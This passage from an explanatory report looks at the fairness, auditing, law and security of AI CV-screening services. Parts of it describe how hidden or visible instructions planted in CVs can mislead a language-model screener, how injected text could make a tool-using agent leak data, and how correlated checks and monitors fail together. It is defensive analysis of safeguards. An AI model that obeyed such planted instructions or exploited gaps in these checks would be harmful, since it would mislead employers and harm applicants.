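A narrow output also leaves less to explain. The redesigned service described earlier returns a form with facts and supporting quotations, which a rejected applicant can check. The years of experience and yes-or-no skill entries are as safe as a score from 1 to 5, but a quotation can contain any words the applicant wrote. The service can show quotations to people and print them in the letter, as long as it never passes them to another model that can use tools.

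### The rules someone has to write

How well CaMeL's data rules work depends on the person who writes them. A rule that allows email only to colleagues in the company directory would prevent leaks but also block every email to an applicant. The employer could add an exception for the address an applicant registered with, and another for the agency that submitted the application. Someone has to make these decisions and revise them when the process changes. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies.

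*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, a simpler protection that needs fewer rules but is cruder. If a sandbox permits email, an attacker can inject an instruction to send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can allow or block each email depending on where its contents came from.

When no rule settles a case, the system asks a person, and people who face constant requests start to approve them without thinking. Prudentia reduces the number of requests by letting a user vouch for a document instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can read and approve the email once instead of making ten separate decisions. With the model o4-mini, this and the rule-aware planning nearly halved the approvals needed over the whole benchmark, from 36.8 with FIDES to 19.2, but the share of tasks completed fell from 75.7% to 73.2%. Vouching for a document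 also gives its author more power, so the user has to read all of it.

Some rules concern the whole process, and CaMeL can't easily express them because it checks each tool call when it happens. An employer might require that every appeal by a rejected applicant eventually reaches a recruiter:

Always (appeal opened ⇒ Eventually (recruiter reviews it))

The service breaks this rule by finishing without a review, not by any single action. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that checks the plan before any tool runs. Software converts the plan into a map of every state it could pass through, and a model checker searches the map for a path that violates the rule. If it finds one, the planner receives that path and tries to repair the plan. The employer learns of the missing review before the service sends any letters. The map simplifies loops, so the checker sometimes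 rejects a safe plan.

### Proving that the enforcement code works

A design's guarantee also depends on the code that enforces it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical treatment of these designs, shows that CaMeL's tags don't record what is revealed when a program skips a branch. Most systems of this kind allow a leak of one yes-or-no answer per run, but an employer would want to know how much could leak over thousands of runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that Python makes plans hard to analyse, partly because errors can redirect a program in ways that aren't obvious from its code.

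Engineers can remove doubt about whether a program has a stated property through formal verification, which means proving it mathematically and checking the proof by computer. This used to take years of expert work, which limited it to a few critical systems. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would make it much cheaper. Nobody has to trust the language model that writes the proof, because a small, carefully verified program checks each step and makes the model try again if the proof is wrong.

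In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs there that had gone unnoticed for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs built on those libraries and show that each one finishes without a crash or memory error. The proofs apply to inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system.

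These libraries don't enforce rules on AI agents, and not crashing is a simpler property than tracking data correctly. But an interpreter like CaMeL's is also ordinary software, and a team could now reasonably aim to prove that it never calls a tool when a rule forbids it. Nobody can prove that the language model reads a CV correctly, because nobody can define correct reading mathematically.

A proof covers only the parts of the system that it describes. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes tested a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The tests found a memory error in the runtime, the supporting software that the program needs to run. The screening service could similarly fail if a flawless interpreter relied on a faulty email program, or if it correctly enforced a rule that listed the wrong recipients.

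## Using human review, audits and law as safeguards

Software that enforces rules can't check whether a score is deserved, so employers usually have a person review what the AI recommends. Experiments show that reviewers often pass on a model's bias, so auditors also need to examine many decisions together. The law determines when an employer needs an audit and who is liable for the results.

### Reviewers who pass on a model's bias

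The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, partly to protect people from discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether oversight has this effect. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

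One group of professionals made decisions without a model. A second group received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored sex and nationality. A third used a model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this third group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals who decided without a model favoured women and Germans. Those using the discriminatory model favoured men and also disadvantaged Italians. They followed that model as readily as others followed the fair one. The fair model removed the bias against men but not the bias over nationality. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much with either model as without one.

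The discriminatory model had this effect even though the professionals chose the applicant a model clearly preferred only about 55% of the time. Frequent disagreement with a model doesn't necessarily correct its bias. Suppose a model recommends 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and a recruiter reverses one recommendation in ten without regard to group. The recruiter then selects 58% of group A (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) and 42% of group B, so the gap shrinks only from 20 percentage points to 16.

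Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much closer agreement with a simulated AI. They recruited participants online in the United States and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them. Participants had four minutes to pick three of five CVs. One candidate was plainly unqualified. The other four were about equally good, and two were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to favour one group. These are the results for high-status jobs:

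| AI recommendations | Chance that a participant picked more White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Equal for both groups | 49% |
| Favoured White candidates 74% of the time | 75% |
| Favoured White candidates 26% of the time | 25% |
| Always favoured White candidates | 90% |
| Never favoured White candidates | 9% |

Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor followed them to some extent. When the AI never favoured White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely than without AI to pick more White candidates.

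The four candidates were equally good, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break the tie in any single case. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would accept a clearly worse candidate, but it does show why a conscientious recruiter can miss discrimination. Each choice is defensible, and the bias appears only across many choices.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people can't reliably do the checking the policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can then legitimise a flawed tool, because officials can point to the human reviewer instead of defending the tool. The screening service could be defended in this way, even though its recruiter never opens applications that score below 70. Green proposes that an organisation first justify using the algorithm at all and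 show evidence that the planned oversight works.

### What makes review more effective

Human review sometimes passes Green's test. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) measured gender fairness on a real recruitment platform, using a ratio where higher is fairer. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. Shortlists from recruiters who reviewed those recommendations scored 0.791, close to the 0.813 for recruiters who searched manually. Recruiters who deliberated longer also produced fairer lists, though they may differ from the others in other ways.

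An employer can encourage deliberation by changing what the AI displays. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk, 2026) compared an AI that recommends an answer with a "hypothesis-driven" one that offers evidence for and against an answer and leaves the conclusion to the user. People who received recommendations needed less evidence to say yes than people without AI, while the hypothesis-driven design caused no detectable shift. Overall accuracy was about the same for both designs, so an employer who checked only accuracy would have missed this difference. The hypothesis-driven design took 48.5 seconds per decision instead of 28.9, which would add about 16 minutes a week for a recruiter who reads 50 CVs in that time.

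The evidence for bias training is weaker. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before they screened CVs. These participants chose candidates who did not fit the stereotype up to 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

Reviewers also need to see the right cases. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranks decisions by an estimate of how much bias affected each one. A review of the top 5% found 55% of the candidates whom bias had harmed, compared with 6% for a random selection. If bias had harmed 40 of 2,000 rejected applicants, a recruiter who read 100 of the rejected CVs would find 22 of them instead of about two. But the ranking only helps with the kind of harm the estimate measures. An applicant whom the service rejected because it lost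 a page of the CV could still be at the bottom of the list.

Another option is to remove the cut-off. The tool in *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) puts applications for academic jobs in a suggested reading order, and the hiring committee still reads all of them and makes every decision. This is practical for about a hundred applications. At the large employers in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), each position attracted 2,404 applications on average. Spending one minute on each would take 40 hours, so a busy recruiter would stop partway down the list, and that point would become the cut-off.

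The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They also put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so the guidance has to come from the employer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a framework whose first step is to write down the task, its risks and the outcomes to measure. In its hiring example, the risk is that the AI underrates applicants' suitability.

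An employer can test its reviewers by adding fictitious applications with recommendations it knows to be wrong. If the reviewers catch 12 out of 40, the review step misses about 70% of such errors, and the employer shouldn't count on it as a main safeguard.

### What New York's required audit measures

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor test them for bias every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two:

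impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

In the first screening-service example, the model advanced 50% of group A and 32% of group B, so the ratio of group B's rate to group A's was 0.64. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish the 0.64 and keep using the tool. Meta's housing ads, by contrast, are subject to court-supervised targets.

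The ratio measures demographic parity, so the screening service scores 0.64 although its error rates are equal. The service could raise the ratio to 0.8 by advancing eight more people from group B, even if all eight were unsuitable.

When a tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may be far from the employer's cut-off. Suppose the median is 55 and applicants need 70 to advance. Half of each group might score above 55, while 20% of group A and 10% of group B reach 70. The published ratio would be 1, but the ratio of the groups' advancement rates would be 0.5.

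Researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. A missing report doesn't prove a violation, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide whether their tools qualify. An employer can therefore cite its human reviewers as a reason not to audit, even if those reviewers nearly always follow the tool.

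Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for all public audits and had found 44 reports by early November 2024. Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York's State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews. The city had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

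### Passing overall and failing job by job

An employer can comply fully and still miss discrimination if the audit combines different jobs. A Stanford-led team, Bommasani and colleagues, studied 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics assessed for 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. A model trained on the game results of current employees in the role then classified each applicant as recommended or not recommended.

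Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, giving an impact ratio of 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold. The researchers then tested each position separately, counting it as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data, and those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications.

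Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) illustrates the difference with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The invented figures below show how two such gaps can cancel out.

| | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67, against group B |
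| Warehouse job | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.67, against group A |
| Both jobs | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |

To check whether chance could explain the finance gap, the auditor divides the difference between the two selection rates by the size of difference that chance typically produces:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for the two groups combined. For the finance job, z = 0.2 / √[0.25 × (1/200 + 1/200)] = 4. This is above the usual threshold of 1.96, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

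Testing each job separately can miss adverse impact when a job has few applicants. With 30 applicants from each group and the same selection rates, z falls to about 1.5, and the job passes the test despite a ratio of 0.67. The auditor can combine several rounds of hiring for the same role to reduce this problem. When an auditor tests hundreds of jobs, some will also fail by chance. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this. Without the correction, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants would have been 17.6% instead of 10.6%.

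Pooling jobs can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose a finance job advances 20% of applicants from each group and a warehouse job advances 60%. If 300 of group A's 400 applicants choose the warehouse job and 300 of group B's 400 choose finance, the overall rates are 50% for A and 30% for B. An auditor who saw only these totals would suspect the model, even though the gap comes from which jobs people applied for.

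Local Law 144 allows the kind of data pooling that hid the gaps at pymetrics. Under the city's guidance, a vendor can give the auditor data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the official example appears to merge all of it. DirectEmployers (2026), an association of employers, points out that US employment law already requires separate analysis of each position.

The gaps appeared even though pymetrics aims to remove bias from every model before use. Outside researchers funded by the company inspected seven of its models and confirmed that their training included a constraint against adverse impact. According to Stanford University (2026), the research team doesn't yet know why the tools are biased. One possible reason is that applicants differed from the people in the data used to correct for bias, which may also have happened in Amsterdam's welfare pilot.

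The study covers one vendor that used games instead of CVs, and its data end in 2022. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups studied. The researchers also couldn't tell which applicants would have done the job well. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

The same data showed that a harm Kim and colleagues had simulated with language models also occurred in real decisions. People who applied to several positions were more likely to be rejected from all of them than if the decisions had been independent. Of those who applied to ten, 4% received no recommendation. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Only the vendor, or a regulator with access to its records,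 can measure this risk.

### What the EU AI Act will require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and it covers both system design and algorithms. At the design level, developers may make a system robust through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against "adversarial examples or model evasion", and these could include adversarial training.

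Article 15 allows redundancy as one way to achieve robustness, so a system without a backup doesn't automatically break the law. The article also sets no minimum robust accuracy, so a developer has to choose and defend a threat model and a test. A backup model doesn't replace measures against evasion, since the same hidden instruction may work on it too.

Employers don't have to comply with these requirements yet. The EU postponed the original date of 2 August 2026 through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The high-risk requirements will now apply to recruitment tools from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, such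 as machinery and medical devices. Applicants' existing GDPR rights to an explanation don't depend on these dates.

The amendments also make fairness tests easier. These tests require information such as applicants' race, which data protection law has made difficult to use. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments extend the legal basis for processing certain personal data to detect bias.

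### US rules and the Workday case

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers practices that disproportionately exclude one race or sex, even if nobody intended it. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. An applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disproportionate effects. Bommasani and colleagues say the consequences for employment policy are unclear. Congress wrote liability for such effects into Title VII in 1991, so the order can't repeal it, and applicants can still sue.

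State rules on AI differ. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring if it has a discriminatory effect, and has required them to tell applicants that they use it. California's rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years. Texas's AI law, also in force since January 2026, requires proof of intent to discriminate, so a disproportionate effect alone could break the Illinois law but not the Texas one. In December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

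*Mobley v. Workday*, a California case, concerns whether a software vendor can be liable as well as the employer. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, blames Workday's software for more than 100 job rejections. He says one arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent, but dismissed his claims that it was an employment agency and that it discriminated intentionally. She found he had plausibly alleged that Workday's software takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than mechanically applying an employer's criteria.

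Workday later argued that applicants' experiences differed too much for a joint case, partly because employers used its tools differently. In May 2025 Lin nevertheless allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. She held that they shared the central question of whether Workday's AI recommendation system disadvantaged older people. The American Bazaar's *Stanford study reveals bias toward Black and Asian applicants in AI hiring* (2026) reports a more recent ruling that Workday must also face claims under California law. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated.

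The distinction between an employer's criteria and a vendor's AI is hard to apply when a decision depends on both. If an employer requires a work permit and the software rejects everyone who answers "no", the criterion is clearly the employer's, but if a vendor's language model gives an applicant 66 out of 100, the vendor's product has contributed to the decision. In the redesigned screening service, the vendor's model might miss an applicant's database experience, and the employer's written rules might then give the incomplete form a 66. Only a record of each step would show where the mistake arose. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) examines the wider problem of measuring bias and assigning responsibility when a hiring tool contains components from several companies.

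### What an auditor should ask to see

A published impact ratio or a policy that promises human review is not enough to judge a hiring system. An auditor should ask for the following:

1. The number of applicants, people advanced and people interviewed for each job and group, including those whose group is unknown. The auditor can then calculate the ratios at the cut-off the employer actually uses.
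2. Evidence on who was suitable, such as work tests that include some rejected applicants, so that the auditor can check error rates.
3. Recruiters' decisions with and without the AI's recommendations, how often they overruled it for each group, and how many deliberately wrong recommendations they caught.
4. A sample of rejected applications with the extracted text, model output, rules and letter for each. The auditor should try to work out from these records whether an employer's rule, a vendor's model or a recruiter caused the rejection.
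5. The threat model, the attacks that testers tried and the number that succeeded, together with the results of the last test of the backup plan.
6. A list of every vendor and model version, with the dates of changes.
7. The problems that the last audit found, what the employer changed in response, and measurements taken after the change.

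## Combining measures when the properties conflict

An employer that works on fairness, explainability and resistance to evasion separately can damage one while improving another. It can avoid some of these conflicts by acting at a different level, but in others it has to choose which property to put first.

### Robust training can widen accuracy gaps

Adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the reduction can be larger for some classes than for others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of pictures in each class. The table gives error rates for two classes.

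| | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, unaltered pictures | 11.3% | 1.8% |
| Adversarial training, unaltered pictures | 34.8% | 6.1% |
| Adversarial training, under attack | 82.7% | 34.3% |

The ordinary model got every attacked picture wrong, so robust training helped both classes, but cars far more than cats. It also raised the error rate on unaltered pictures by 23.5 percentage points for cats and only 4.3 for cars.

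Xu and colleagues explain the gap with two classes, one of which varies more than the other. For example, a model might place every case on a line, with the compact class centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the varied class centred on +2 with a standard deviation of 2. The best single boundary for unaltered cases is at about −0.34, which misclassifies 5% of the compact class and 12% of the varied one. If an attacker pushes every case 1 unit towards the other class, about twice as many compact cases as varied ones lie near that boundary, so moving it to about +0.24 reduces total errors under attack. On unaltered cases, the move lowers the compact class's error rate to 1% but raises the varied class's to 19%.

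*Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) cites evidence that, for images too, training against larger changes widens the gaps in error rate between classes. To reduce these gaps, engineers can limit how far any class's error rate exceeds the average, or adjust the strength of the training attacks for each class. *GF-Score* (2026) offers a way to measure the gaps in a finished model without attacking or retraining it.

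Picture classes are not protected groups, however, and the evidence about people is less clear. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and found that robust training did not widen the gap between men and women. On unaltered data, their small neural network gave men the favourable prediction 18.6 percentage points more often than women after ordinary training, and 18.3 points more often after robust training. Under attack, the gap grew to 24.2 points after ordinary training and 18.9 points after robust training.

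They then added a limit on the difference between the groups' average predictions. Under attack, this reduced the gap to 9.6 points and lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy for high earners and for everyone else) by 3.1 points. But the limit also reversed another gap. The model had correctly identified high-earning men 9.9 points more often than high-earning women, but with the limit it identified the women 9.8 points more often, an example of the conflict between fairness criteria. The study used one dataset and three training runs, so the exact figures may not hold in other settings.

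Fairness corrections can also weaken robustness. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes research in which such corrections moved training cases closer to the decision boundary, where a smaller change can flip the result.

The screening service can avoid part of this conflict by removing hidden text before scoring, because that doesn't change the model's decision boundary. But a filter can also be unfair. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 test of seven detectors of AI-written text, in which one detector flagged nearly 98% of English exam essays by Chinese students. An employer that used such a detector to catch invented CVs would wrongly accuse many people who write in a second language. The employer should count each filter's false alarms by group and have a person check flagged applications instead of rejecting them.

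### Explanations can help people game or copy a model

In the redesigned service, the rejection letter to the applicant who scored 66 includes the starting score and four of the eight entries in the points tables. Letters to three more applicants, with two, three and five years of experience, could supply the other four entries if one of those applicants had only two of the required skills. Anyone with all four letters could then calculate a CV's score without applying, which defeats a limit of one application per person.

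Keeping the rule secret gives limited protection. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that people still try to improve their results when they don't know the rule. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) shows that hiding a fixed rule loses its advantage once people pool what they know, for example when applicants compare letters.

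Partial secrecy gave more accurate results than full disclosure in a simulation in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026). A rule that ignored gaming was 62.9% accurate once people gamed it. A rule designed for people who knew it exactly reached 88.4%, and leaving people unsure which of three possible rules applied increased accuracy to 99.2%. The simulation used artificial data that a simple rule could separate. An employer would also struggle to use the idea in the EU, where applicants can ask for the principles the service actually applied.

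Explanations can help people copy complex models too. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) describes an attack in which an attacker trains a copy on both the model's decisions and its counterfactuals. Each counterfactual gives the attacker a second example with a known answer, on the other side of the decision boundary. *SoK* (2026), a review of such attacks, reports that an attack guided by LIME and SHAP produced a close copy of a simple medical model after 100 queries.

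*Cutpurse* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested which part of the explanations helped that attack. Knowing which features mattered most gave no systematic advantage. The ranges into which LIME groups values raised the copy's agreement with the original by up to 41 percentage points, but attackers could calculate similar ranges from their own data. Withholding those details would therefore not have protected the models. The result covers standard LIME and SHAP explanations of models for tabular data, not the counterfactuals in the rejection letter.

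Giving applicants and auditors different explanations eases the conflict. Applicants need only what the letter tells them. An auditor also needs the full points tables, the filter's rules and the results of attack tests, under a duty of confidentiality. Honest applicants lose nothing if they don't know which font sizes trigger the filter. The points are harder to keep secret because applicants can work them out by pooling their letters, so the employer should assume that applicants know them and rely on evidence that is hard to fake.

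### Fairness tests need private data

A fairness test by ethnic group requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR normally forbids employers to process. The same rule covers health, religion and sexual orientation. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that the rule does not cover age or gender, so an employer can test for fairness by those characteristics more easily.

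The July 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act created an exception that lets organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as developers, process sensitive personal data to correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that users are included because bias can also result from what they do. According to *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the processing must be strictly necessary, and synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate. The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It also can't give other parties access, so an employer relying on this exception can't send an outside auditor a list of applicants' ethnicities.

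A separate body can instead collect the data with applicants' consent. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), in *Co-designing for Compliance*, designed such a system with the job platform InfoJobs. The body asks applicants only after they know the hiring decision, so that they don't feel pressure to agree. It then splits each answer into two numbers:

1. Suppose the code for group B is 2. Software picks a random number, say 57.
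2. The employer receives 2 + 57 = 59, and the separate body keeps −57. The software deletes the original answer and the random number.
3. The two organisations' computers jointly calculate each group's results through multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that never reveals the sum for any individual.

People who decline get a dummy code, so the employer can't tell who took part. InfoJobs ran the calculations on about 1.78 million applications in 46 minutes, so the computing is practical. However, the company itself acted as the separate body and used only age and gender. The design fails if the two organisations secretly combine their numbers.

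Applicants have to be willing to take part. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 833 job seekers in Europe, who trusted research centres more than commercial companies. Even if a trusted body collects the data, the applicants who share it may be unrepresentative. Suppose the service advances 40 of 100 applicants in each group. In group B, 80% of the advanced applicants share their data, but only 40% of the rejected ones do. The shared records for group B then show 32 of 56 people advancing (57%), so the service appears to favour that group.

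### When layers add up

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of the CVs that contain a hidden instruction, and the service stops a CV if either check catches it. If the misses are independent, 1% of these CVs get past both checks (0.1 × 0.1). If both checks miss the same CVs, 10% still get past.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between, where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses:

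share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

For two checks that each miss 10%, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation between misses | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by both checks | 1% | 3.25% | 5.5% | 10% |

Making the second check more accurate can help more than making it less correlated with the first. At a correlation of 0.36, the two checks together miss 4.2% of cases. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%, while halving the second check's miss rate instead reduces it to 2.9%.

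False alarms also add up. If each check wrongly flags 5% of honest applications, and these errors are independent, the two together flag 9.75%.

### Testing for shared failures

An employer can measure how much two checks' misses overlap by planting instructions in test CVs. Suppose testers put instructions in 400 CVs and each check misses 40. If the misses were independent, about 4 CVs would get past both checks. If 16 do, the joint miss rate is 4%, and the correlation between the misses is (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.33.

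To see whether chance could explain the overlap, a tester can shuffle one check's results thousands of times and count how often at least 16 misses coincide. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) shuffles results only among cases of similar difficulty, so that cases that are hard for every check don't account for the overlap.

Testers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask models about pairs of opposite statements. For CVs, these could be "Ana has more years of experience than Ben" and "Ben has more years of experience than Ana". If two models each label both statements true, both have made an error. But if both label only the false statement true, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error. The test therefore gives a minimum for shared errors and can't show that there are none.

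### How often language models fail together

Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. With errors this correlated, adding more models could never provide the equivalent of more than about 2.6 independent votes.

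A more recent legal test, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), gave a similar result. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so disagreement among the models can still show a person which questions to check, even when the vote is wrong.

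Choosing a different kind of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specifically for such judgements. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by training simple classifiers to label statements true or false from the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

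Correlated errors also distort tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their shared errors as correct. When an employer tests its checks, people rather than a model should therefore supply the correct answers. The second layer should also use different evidence from the first where possible, such as by comparing the file's text with the visible page.

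### A plan for the screening service

The plan below starts from the redesigned service with its form and fixed rules. The answers to the four questions about information, visibility, composition and enforcement determine the level in each row. The numerical limits are examples, and an employer should set its own before testing.

| Requirement | Level | Measure | Test that would show failure | Remaining risk |
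|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants from groups A and B are equally likely to reach an interview | Design first, algorithm if a gap remains | Score only job-related facts, and have recruiters read applications in random order | Work tests that include rejected applicants show a gap above 5 points | Small groups can hide a gap |
| Names and hobbies don't affect the form | Design | Remove them before the model reads the CV | Forms for matched CVs differ more than forms from repeated runs | Proxies in the work history |
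| Rejected applicants can correct the facts and learn what would have changed the decision | Design | Build the letter from the rules and quote the CV | Staff make the change that a letter suggests, and the decision stays the same | Applicants may not notice an error or may not appeal |
| Text that people can't see doesn't raise the score | Design | Remove it during extraction | Any of 300 CVs scores higher with hidden text | New ways to hide text |
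| Visible instructions don't raise the score | Algorithm, with a filter as a second layer | Use a model trained to resist injection | Any of 300 inserted instructions raises a score | New wording, and failures shared by the model and the filter |
| Invented skills don't win an interview | Design | Give the highest scorers a supervised work test | A tester with an invented skill gets an interview | Someone else may take the test |
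| A misled model can't contact anyone or read other applications | Design | Give the model one CV at a time and no tools | Testers replace the model's output with hostile text and trigger a forbidden action | Faults in the permissions or the code |
| Fairness tests don't reveal anyone's ethnicity to the employer | Design | Have a separate body hold half of each split answer | A tester recovers an answer from the employer's records | The two organisations may combine their data |

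The fairness test needs the most data. If about half of suitable applicants reach an interview, the employer needs roughly 1,600 suitable applicants from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5 percentage points. A smaller employer that pools several rounds of hiring to reach this number will learn of a problem late.

A change in one row can also affect another. If the employer makes the injection filter stricter, it should recount false alarms by group. If it adds detail to the rejection letter, testers should try to use that detail to raise a weak CV's score. The test records also need protection. The checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes checking whether logs capture every access to sensitive data and whether an auditor can verify that the data was deleted.
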